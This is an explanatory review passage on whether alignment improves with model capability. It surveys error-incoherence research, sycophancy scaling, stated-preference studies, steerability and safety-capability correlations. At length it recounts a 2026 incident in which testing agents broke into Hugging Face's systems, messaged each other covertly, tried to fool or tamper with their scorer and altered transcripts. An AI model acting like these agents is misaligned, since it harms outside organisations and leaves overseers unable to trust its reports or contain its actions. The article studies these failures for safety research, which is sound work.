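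The team found much the same results on GPQA and in two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, except that Llama 3 didn't follow the upward trend on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM (2026), a LessWrong writer, objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments. As Gemma 3 models grew, error-incoherence fell in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward slopes for Qwen3 look like noise.

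A co-author of the paper replied that the balance of evidence depends on how one weighs the experiments, since the survey and an experiment with small networks both linked greater ability to less coherence. The survey deserves little weight here because it measured opinions. In its summary for Anthropic's blog, the team calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent", which seems a fair reading of the results. The results support the claim that size doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, but not the claim that larger models are generally more incoherent.

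Hägele and colleagues predict that failures will become more incoherent as people give more capable models longer and harder tasks. But a task that is hard for one model may be easy for a better one, and on easy questions larger models made more consistent errors. The prediction therefore depends on whether the difficulty of the tasks people assign grows faster than the models' ability.

### Networks that imitate an optimizer

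The experiment with small networks bears more directly on inner alignment, because the researchers tried to train something like a mesa-optimizer. They had a simple program move in steps of fixed length towards the lowest point of a four-dimensional, valley-shaped function, which curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another. They recorded 20,000 paths from random starting points and trained networks to predict each step from the current position. The networks were transformers, the type used in language models, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters.

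Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own, with each predicted step determining its next position. The researchers repeated this from 4,096 starting points. Here bias reflects how far the average endpoint is from the lowest point of the valley, and variance reflects how much the endpoints scatter. Both fell as networks grew, but bias fell much faster. Hägele and colleagues conclude that networks learn the correct objective faster than they learn to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

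RobertM objects that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability. Nothing suggests that they tended towards some other point in the valley. One of the authors found this confusing, since a propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a lack of ability can cause such a tendency. But RobertM is right if a system can show a propensity only when it could have done otherwise, because the smaller networks couldn't follow the path to the lowest point.

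David Johnston, who disputed several of RobertM's points in the comments, thinks the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good optimizers. The evidence is limited because every walk in the training data headed for the same lowest point. The networks had no plausible alternative target to learn, such as the red objects in the maze example, so the experiment couldn't show which of two equally rewarded objectives a larger network would learn.

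The networks also always output the digits they gave the highest probability, so each would take the same path every time from a given starting point. The variance therefore measured differences between starting points, not between repeated attempts, and a network that reliably went wrong in one part of the valley would have added to it.

### Incoherent errors and incoherent agents

RobertM mainly objects that the paper uses "incoherence" in a technical sense but draws conclusions that depend on its ordinary meaning. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence close to 1, even though it rarely fails and most people would call it highly coherent.

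A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* agreed that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion. The paper's abstract on the website of ICLR, a machine learning conference, still says that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The revised paper says instead that their failures become more incoherent, and it uses the term "error-incoherence" throughout. The team also corrected its blog post, which an author admitted was sloppy in parts.

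An author defended the substance, however, arguing that if a model fails inconsistently, the goal it pursues when it fails will differ between copies and over time, so its failures are less likely to add up to something like a takeover. This is somewhat reassuring about plans that need many copies to cooperate, but less so about harm that a single agent can do. The ratio compares separate attempts at a task, so an agent that adopted a different wrong goal on each attempt and pursued it skilfully to the end would have a high error-incoherence. One of the authors acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors are consistent within a single attempt.

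Johnston doubts that such an agent would be stable. To pursue its goal for long, it would have to remember what the goal was, and if it forgot overnight, it might adopt a different one the next day. Current agents often lose track of things, but developers are working to fix this because it also ruins the tasks customers want done.

Another commenter objected that the measure would treat deliberate variation as noise. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors, for example, is to choose at random, so an expert player's moves and losses would vary from game to game.

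RobertM complains that the paper basically assumes away deceptively aligned systems. A co-author replied that a deceptive schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. That is true when the system acts on its hidden goal. But in a test where it behaves well, its only errors may be occasional slips, so it would look harmless and incoherent. Low bias is therefore reassuring only if the tests include situations in which a deceptive system would act on its hidden goal.

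Most of the tests were also exams. When a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question, it has most likely learned something false. It gains nothing from the error and shows no sign of pursuing another goal. Bias on GPQA and MMLU therefore mostly measures a lack of knowledge, and so of capability, although the paper compares bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective. The safety questions come closer to measuring goals, but they only record what a model says it would do. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

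One of the authors defended extrapolating from such tests, saying that patterns measured in small systems have often held in much larger ones, and that this is a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments. Johnston adds that the results could still matter as a test of Soares's view that capabilities carry over to new situations further than alignment does. If Soares is right, a very able system would have a good general planner and a wrong objective. A good planner seldom has reason to act at random, so the system's failures should be mostly consistent, and finding that able systems fail inconsistently would count against the theory. Johnston considers the paper's results extremely weak evidence of this kind, but welcomes the attempt to get any.

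The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. A language model is a *dynamical system*, a system in which each state leads to the next by some rule, and only a vanishingly small fraction of all dynamical systems steadily optimize one objective. RobertM replied, with an argument written by Claude, that systems that produce grammatical English are also that rare, yet training produces them without difficulty. One of the authors accepted the comparison and said it illustrated the paper's point, that developers have to work for every such property. Developers are already working hard to make agents finish long tasks, but the author answered that this work reduces the total error and doesn't particularly push the remaining errors to be consistent or random.

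### Two kinds of bias

In their discussion, Hägele and colleagues split bias itself into two parts:

bias = bias_mesa + bias_spec

The first part, bias_mesa, measures how far the model's average behaviour departs from the training objective. The second, bias_spec, measures how far the training objective departs from what the developers intended. They correspond roughly to failures of inner and outer alignment. The two can partly cancel, for instance if a model fails to learn the worst part of a badly chosen objective.

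The researchers expect both variance and bias_mesa to go to zero as models become more capable. Nothing about greater capability corrects a badly chosen training objective, so they worry that bias_spec would come to dominate wherever developers specify the objective poorly. Suppose that a model has a bias_mesa of 0.3, a bias_spec of 0.1 and a variance of 0.16 (all invented). Then

error = (0.3 + 0.1)² + 0.16 = 0.32

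and half of the error is incoherent. If greater capability removed the variance and the bias_mesa, the error would fall to 0.1² = 0.01, and all of it would be consistent. The paper's prediction that capable systems will fail incoherently therefore applies only where the training objective is good. With a bad one, a very capable system would fail rarely but always in the same direction. This is why the researchers want more work on misspecified goals and on reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how developers score it.

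If the researchers are right, inner alignment comes with capability, and the lasting safety problem is choosing the right training objective. That would largely settle the title question in favour of the capability view. But they only expect this and haven't shown it, and they never measured the two parts of the bias separately. They believed that the training objectives for their tasks were not meaningfully misspecified, which would make nearly all the bias they observed bias_mesa. The observed bias shrank as models grew, but on exam questions this could just mean that larger models know more.

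One of the authors, replying to RobertM, explained the expectation by saying that a model comes to match the training goal perfectly as training drives its loss to zero. This holds for the situations that occur in training. The CoinRun agent had no bias of either kind until someone moved the coin. The reward was still for collecting the coin, so bias_spec stayed at zero and the agent's consistent error was entirely bias_mesa.

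To find out whether such errors become rarer as agents get larger, researchers would have to train agents of several sizes with a correct reward and a misleading clue, then remove the clue and measure the consistent part of each agent's error. Hägele and colleagues' exams, software repairs and mathematical valley contained no such clue by design.

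## Which tendencies strengthen in larger and more capable models

Developers often release language models in several sizes, so researchers can check whether a tendency grows or shrinks as models get larger. These comparisons measure particular tendencies, such as agreeing with the user, and rarely show what objective a model has learned. Many also involve models that differ in training as well as size.

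### Agreeing with the user

In 2022, Perez and colleagues used language models to write tests of other models' behaviour. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. This tendency to tell users what they already believe is called *sycophancy*.

Their models had up to 52 billion parameters. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, gave the same kind of test to Google's PaLM models, which have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. In this test, the user states an opinion on a question with no correct answer, for instance in politics or philosophy, and asks for the model's view. Sycophancy increased by 19.8% from the smallest model to the middle one, and by another 10.0% from the middle one to the largest. Instruction tuning, which trains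 a model to follow instructions, increased it by 26.0% in the smallest model, more than making the model almost eight times larger did.

Wei and colleagues saw no obvious reason why size should make models more sycophantic. One explanation they mention is that larger models are better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. If so, the trend partly reflects skill, since a small model may be just as inclined to agree but unable to tell which answer the user would agree with.

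They also tested the instruction-tuned models on 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. All but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but the models tended to agree with a sum when the user claimed to agree with it. These models could evidently give the right answer, so their failure is closer to what Chen and colleagues called misalignment than to incompetence.

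The researchers changed this behaviour with a short fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps on claims whose truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. The larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, whatever the user said, although the training data contained no mathematics. The smallest model began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. On the opinion questions, all the models became less sycophantic, by 4.7% to 10.0%.

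In newer studies, sycophancy mostly decreases as models get larger. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reports that when a user kept disagreeing, larger models held their position for longer and changed it less often. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user stated a wrong one. But models of every size were more accurate when the user was right than when the user was wrong, and larger models tended to be more confident even when they abandoned a correct answer.

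The trend may have reversed partly because the newer tests often have correct answers. Knowledge gives a model a reason to resist a user who is wrong about a fact, but not one who merely has a political opinion. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studies 56 open models with between 0.3 and 32 billion parameters. It tries to separate a model's *margin*, roughly how clearly it favours the right answer, from its sensitivity to manipulation. Larger models had a greater margin with or without instruction tuning. Larger base models, which have had no instruction tuning, were slightly more sensitive to manipulation, while larger instruction-tuned models were less sensitive. The effect of size on sensitivity therefore depends on how developers train the model.

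Size also explains only part of the difference between models. *SyPS* (2026) measures how much social cues in a prompt change a model's answers. The largest model tested, with 70 billion parameters, was the least sensitive to these cues, but models with 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely.

Some kinds of sycophancy seem to require ability. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1 received wrong hints on 100 hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never gave in to the hint, while GPT-5.1 did so 8 times. The paper's explanation is that a model has to be fairly capable to construct a plausible argument from its own working to the wrong answer. GPT-3.5 was sycophantic in 24–32% of cases on an easier set of problems, so its perfect record on the hard ones probably doesn't mean it was more principled. GPT-5.1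 could rationalize wrong hints but usually didn't, so the ability isn't sufficient. However, the comparison covers only two models, which are several generations apart and differ in much besides ability.

### Choosing between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for something more like a system of goals than a single habit such as sycophancy. They described 500 possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They presented these in pairs to 23 chat models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" or "B". They asked most questions ten times and reversed the order of the options, since a model may favour whichever comes first.

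From the answers they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. In their formula, an outcome x has an average value μ(x), and the variance σ²(x) allows for inconsistent answers:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose, for example, a model gives x an average value of 1 and y an average value of 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84% of the time. A model's preferences are consistent if one set of values predicts most of its choices.

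Mazeika and colleagues compared this consistency with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had more definite preferences, and the estimated values predicted their choices more accurately. They also had fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time.

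The models' free answers also became more consistent with these values. For example, the researchers asked models which single painting they would save from a fire at a certain museum. The most capable models named the option they valued most in over 60% of such questions.

This trend may partly reflect better reading comprehension. A model that doesn't understand the options can't have consistent preferences between them, and MMLU also tests whether a model can handle multiple-choice questions. Even GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes picked the same letter after the options were swapped, with GPT-4o favouring "A" and Claude "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose, and averaging over both orders did make the estimated values more accurate. But a weak model that always picks "A" could equally be confused.

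Another criticism is that the choices depend on the wording and context of the question. Mazeika and colleagues tested this for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the questions, relabelling the options and placing the questions after long software logs. The values stayed much the same. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's deployment context changes which countries it prefers. Both results can be true, since a model may answer consistently when a question is reworded but differently when it is given a different job. Mazeika and colleagues also ran these tests on only two models from one company, so the results don't show that preferences become more stable across contexts as models grow.

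Consistent answers also don't necessarily lead to consistent effort, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they promised newer models the outcomes those models preferred. The increase that Mazeika and colleagues measured is therefore mainly in how consistently models state their preferences.

### Steering models with a prompt

If greater ability made models more determined to pursue their own goals, instructions should have less effect on larger models. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) tested this with six versions of the open model Qwen3. The paper distinguishes capability from *steerability*, which is how reliably people can shift a model's behaviour towards what they intend.

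The test has 76 written scenarios that invite behaviour useful for almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself or evading monitoring. Hoscilowicz added a short text to each prompt that either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or forbade deception, resistance to shutdown and similar behaviour. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each response proposed or endorsed such behaviour, and the table gives the share that did.

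| Qwen3 model | Prompt encourages it | Prompt forbids it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 4 billion parameters | 65.91% | 23.53% | 42.38 |
| Base, 30 billion | 60.00% | 25.35% | 34.65 |
| Instruction-tuned, 4 billion | 71.83% | 4.23% | 67.60 |
| Instruction-tuned, 30 billion | 81.69% | 2.82% | 78.87 |
| Reasoning, 4 billion | 81.69% | 9.86% | 71.83 |
| Reasoning, 30 billion | 73.24% | 4.23% | 69.01 |

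Model size had no consistent effect on the gap, which grew with size in the instruction-tuned models and shrank in the other two kinds. Instruction tuning widened the gap by 25 points in the smaller model and 44 in the larger one. When the prompt forbade the behaviour, the larger instruction-tuned and reasoning models showed less of it than the smaller ones, but for the instruction-tuned models the difference was only about one scenario. Hoscilowicz himself advises against drawing conclusions from differences of a few points.

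These results count against the idea that control necessarily weakens as models grow, at least between 4 and 30 billion parameters. They are weaker evidence of what the models tend to do when not steered, because every prompt pushed them in one direction or the other. Steerability also depends partly on ability, since a model has to understand an instruction to follow it. A deceptively aligned model would presumably obey the prohibition as long as it suspected a test.

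They do show that the same model, with the same skills, can display very different tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found this for ordinary traits too. When they prompted GPT-4o to adopt levels of risk aversion from −3 to 3, the level they measured in its choices ranged from about −2.2 to 2.4. High steerability also creates a risk, which Hoscilowicz emphasizes for models that anyone can download. If a developer can suppress a behaviour with a sentence or two, an attacker can encourage it just as easily.

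### Correlating safety with capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general way to check whether a safety test measures anything besides capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began with the scores of several dozen language models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 70% of the variation among chat models, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

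ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 in capability and 2, 1, 3 and 4 in safety. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1.

The table shows some results for chat models. A higher score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

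| Benchmark or measure | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions about people | 0.33 |
| Calibration error | Being confident only as often as one is right | 0.20 |
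| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues noted that ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure what the model does. But they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation with capability.

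Ren and colleagues are openly critical of the kind of argument this subject depends on, listing the contrasts between capability and "aimability", and between ordinary and goal misgeneralization, among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research. In their view, if a company can raise its alignment scores just by training a larger model, calling the result alignment adds nothing. This is a fair criticism of MT-Bench, since people prefer competent answers. It doesn't settle whether inner alignment is a capability, because MT-Bench doesn't test models in situations where two objectives that earned equal scores in training lead to different behaviour. Ren and colleagues accept that if dangerous exceptions persist as models improve, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

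A strong correlation also doesn't by itself make a property a capability. Companies that can afford more computing power may also spend more on safety training, so safety and capability could rise together even if neither caused the other. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that higher general ability went with fewer successful attacks across ten models in ten languages, with a correlation of −0.47. Removing the average differences between models and between languages shrank the correlation to −0.03.

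A benchmark can also combine a capability with something else. The Brier score, a common measure of how good a model's probabilities are, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy in language models. It is the sum of a calibration term and a term that shrinks as accuracy improves. Calibration error measured separately had the correlation of 0.20 shown in the table.

A negative correlation with capability doesn't make something a propensity either. The biology test measures knowledge, and its correlation is negative only because Ren and colleagues count ignorance as safer. A better way to separate propensity from capability is to change one while keeping the other roughly fixed, as Wei and colleagues did when they reduced sycophancy with a short course of training.

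### Repeating the test on newer models

*PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' popularity in a public ranking, LMArena, and how safely they behave as agents. It concludes that making models more capable doesn't in itself make them safer.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, measuring capability with MMLU and the science exam GPQA. Capability had a correlation of 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so models with higher scores tended to behave worse in those scenarios. When the researchers expanded the group to 40 models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, but the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether the relationship had really changed.

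They had already seen that results from a small group of models can be misleading. Among their first seven models, recognizing harmless behaviour by other agents had a correlation of −0.64 with refusing or failing to carry out harmful tasks, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

The split between recognizing unsafe behaviour and acting safely also reappeared. The ability to tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's behaviour correlated at 0.71 with MMLU scores. AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, has a different problem because it counts a failed attempt as safe. The top score of the small Llama 3.1 8B may therefore partly reflect incompetence, as with the small computer-using agents that Shayegani and colleagues tested.

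Models with similar exam scores often differed in safety depending on their developer. Among models from the same developer, capability had little relation to safety on average. Mistral Large chose blackmail or leaks in 85% of decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 1%. Wang and colleagues caution that they had only a few models from each developer and that exams may not measure the abilities an agent needs. Still, we would expect this pattern if training choices mattered more than general ability.

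"Safety" may also be too broad a category to have a single relationship with scale. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks and finds that benchmarks for the same capability tend to rank models similarly, while benchmarks for the same safety concept often don't. This may be because a concept such as bias covers several different things, and not because the safety tests are bad.

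### Ability, consistency and content

The ability to pursue goals strengthens most clearly. More knowledgeable models succeed at more tasks and seem better at connecting means with ends. Mazeika and colleagues gave models 20 scenarios in which an early situation, such as working hard, makes a later one, such as a promotion, more or less likely. More capable models valued the early situations more in line with the outcomes they made likely. The effect disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for instance by having hard work reduce the chance of promotion.

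Larger and more capable models are more consistent in the goals they say they prefer, but the evidence that their actions also become more consistent is much weaker. For example, their errors don't reliably become less incoherent as model size increases.

Models' goals don't all change in a reassuring direction as capability increases. In *Utility Engineering*, more capable models were more averse to gaining power by force, which is reassuring, but their moderate liking for other kinds of power didn't change. Less reassuringly, they were more opposed to future changes in their own values, although the researchers found no sign that the models actively resist such changes. Capable models' values also resembled each other more closely, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same text. This agreement didn't make the values good. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would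 trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Developers can change what a model prefers without making it larger. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on American census data. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The experiment measured only the model's stated preferences and did not test whether it would act on them.

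## When an agent pursues its assigned task too far

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read what hundreds of highly capable agents did and wrote in their reasoning over several days, whereas much of the other evidence about what models pursue comes from small games or from models' answers to questions.

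OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Any other approach counted as a failure under the instructions. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and one another.

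Many of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness gave no way to reach the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30–40% of its programs. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which gave them access to parts of its production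 systems and some private data. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work with other agents. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it, and some hoped that Hugging Face held information about how it worked. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the flag.

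### What the agents were after

OpenAI writes that the agents wanted to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, think the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, since many were already sure that their task had no solution. The investigators took 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and had AI agents label the reasons they expressed. An agent could have more than one reason.

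| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The two accounts may not differ much. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30. But Wijk and colleagues say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and they didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

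The evidence has a wider weakness. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and only six days on site, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, and it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed any.

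### Whether they could have stopped

OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorization. It took great skill, and weaker agents would presumably have failed. That skill explains why the attack succeeded, but not why the agents attempted it.

To test whether a model could have done what was asked, we first have to decide what was asked. If the task was impossible, it can't have been to retrieve the flag by the permitted route. OpenAI would presumably have preferred an agent to give up and report that the task was broken, and the agents seem to have been able to do this. Many concluded that their task was impossible. One noted in its reasoning that the user had authorized only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. At least one recognized another agent's activity as malicious and decided to stay out of it.

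In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended. The researchers found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of the task. This is evidence against what Fortune (2026) suggested in July, before these findings came out, which was that the AI hadn't known it was hacking and was just completing a task. A Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's own account told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". If the agents hadn't known, the incident would have been closer to incompetence, by the standard that Chen and colleagues applied to Codex.

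OpenAI has since built a test of how often models try to compromise infrastructure while they work on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of attempts could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. A system prompt doesn't make a model worse at hacking, so most of this drop probably reflects a change in propensity, unless the commercial software also gave the models fewer ways to escape.

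### The assigned goal and the rewarded one

One can read the incident as persistence toward an assigned goal. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, and that an agent's chance of joining the message board and the attack could rise with the difficulty of the task and the amount of reasoning it did. An agent that keeps trying to solve an impossible task will run out of permitted methods and try ones that aren't permitted. On this reading, the goal came from the prompt and was fine, but the agents pursued it too far.

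Some of what the agents did doesn't fit this explanation well. Their assigned task was to exploit a particular weakness, but faking a transcript would only help them get a pass. At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts expressed interest in such tampering, and about 7% altered small parts of their own records, mostly as tests. However, the prompt mentioned failing, so the agents may have understood getting a pass as part of the task.

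Many agents also risked failing their own task to help others. In one case, other agents urged an agent with a very large remaining budget to end its run early so that they might learn something about the scorer. It agreed, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero. Agents that made such sacrifices may have had little to lose, because many of them believed that seeing the flag had disqualified them. But agents also shared discoveries freely when this didn't help with their own task, and the investigators noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. An agent devoted only to its assigned task would presumably have been more selfish.

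The ratio that Everitt and colleagues use to measure goal-directedness doesn't help when the task is impossible. An agent using its full ability would do no better than one acting at random, so the ratio is undefined.

OpenAI's review of its own training supports a different reading, that the agents had learned to pursue a high score by whatever means worked. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it exactly, and earned the reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a certain time, but the interface had no setting for this. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time, and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and out-of-bounds probing of infrastructure increased over one of them.

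If this explains the attack, the agents' learned objective may have matched their rewards quite well. Training would have rewarded something OpenAI didn't want, which is a failure of outer alignment. Under the 2019 definitions, a model that breaks into a computer to get a better score could then be inner aligned.

The help that agents gave one another is a better candidate for a failure of inner alignment. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes that the improvised messaging began as a generalization from that training. Helping other agents may usually have coincided with reward when the agents were working on the same job. On ExploitGym the other agents had separate tasks, and an agent would have gained nothing by ruining its own run to help them. This resembles the agent that kept collecting keys after they had stopped being useful. But OpenAI also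 found that training had sometimes reinforced the use of improvised channels, so the rewards may be part of the cause here too.

Nobody outside OpenAI has yet tested these explanations. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for inquiries into the root causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A reader objected on Redwood Research's blog that "score-seeking" is a plausible interpretation of what the agents did but still an inference, since nobody observed the motive directly. The agents' written reasoning makes their motive easier to infer than it would be from their actions alone, but it doesn't settle whether they pursued a score for its own sake or thought a passing result was what the user had asked for.

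The agents don't seem to have been deceptively aligned in the sense of the 2019 paper, which would have meant trying to hide their objective from their developers. In their written reasoning about altered transcripts, they stated their aim of fooling the automated scorer and made little effort to hide it. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to evade people.

### Weak limits and poor judgement

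The agents did observe some limits. One discovered that it could send email from an account it had no right to use, and considered writing politely to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. When it raised the idea on the message board, another agent vetoed it because it would have been social engineering, and the first agent complied. Both were relying on a computer that agents had already broken into. Another agent found that it could shut down Hugging Face's machines and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using login details it had no right to use.

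Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns only rarely changed what the agents did. They searched all the transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. Some thought that alerting a human wasn't their task, or saw no easy way to do it. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

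That sentence is the best evidence that the agents lacked a firm limit on how they would pursue the task. Carlsmith's proposal for safe motives requires an agent to reject certain actions because of what they are. This agent recognized that the action was out of bounds but let other considerations outweigh that. A limit that can be outweighed is of little use on a hard task, where an agent finds the most reasons to cross it.

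The agents also showed poor judgement. They attacked mainly because they were wrong about the scorer. For reasons the investigators couldn't determine, some thought that Hugging Face might host the scorer or their target programs. Often an agent had no clear idea how the attack would help and only hoped to find something interesting. A sensible person in their position would have seen that the attack had a small chance of a small benefit and was almost certainly wrong.

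If the agents had judged the situation correctly, they would have known that nobody was going to check their transcripts, so they would have had little reason to attack Hugging Face. They would probably have handed in their flags instead and got full marks for tasks they hadn't done. Better judgement would have prevented this break-in but made the cheating more successful, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the agents only needed to be more capable.

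### Focus, distortion and power

When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it said the models had become "hyper-focused" on solving ExploitGym and had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", as quoted by ITWeb. By late August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In the first description, the agents pursued the right goal too hard; in the second, they departed from it. Which description is correct depends on how much of the instructions counts as part of the goal. If the goal was only to obtain a flag, the agents were pursuing it. If the goal was to obtain the flag through the specified weakness, most of them had stopped pursuing it by the time they turned to Hugging Face.

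The economist Daron Acemoglu thinks that people draw the wrong lesson when they imagine machines too intelligent to control. Acemoglu, in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Companies use reinforcement learning to push models toward narrow numerical targets, such as user approval or the share of tasks completed.
2. A model can often do well on such a target by cheating, flattering users or sounding more confident than it should.
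3. Each new target changes the weights of the whole model, so habits that one target rewards may affect its behaviour everywhere.
4. As companies add targets, models therefore gain abilities but become more likely to malfunction.

He compares the result to a car with an impressive engine but no working steering or brakes. Others see a supercar that wants to take the wheel from its driver. He recommends simpler targets that are harder to game, and applications built for one field at a time.

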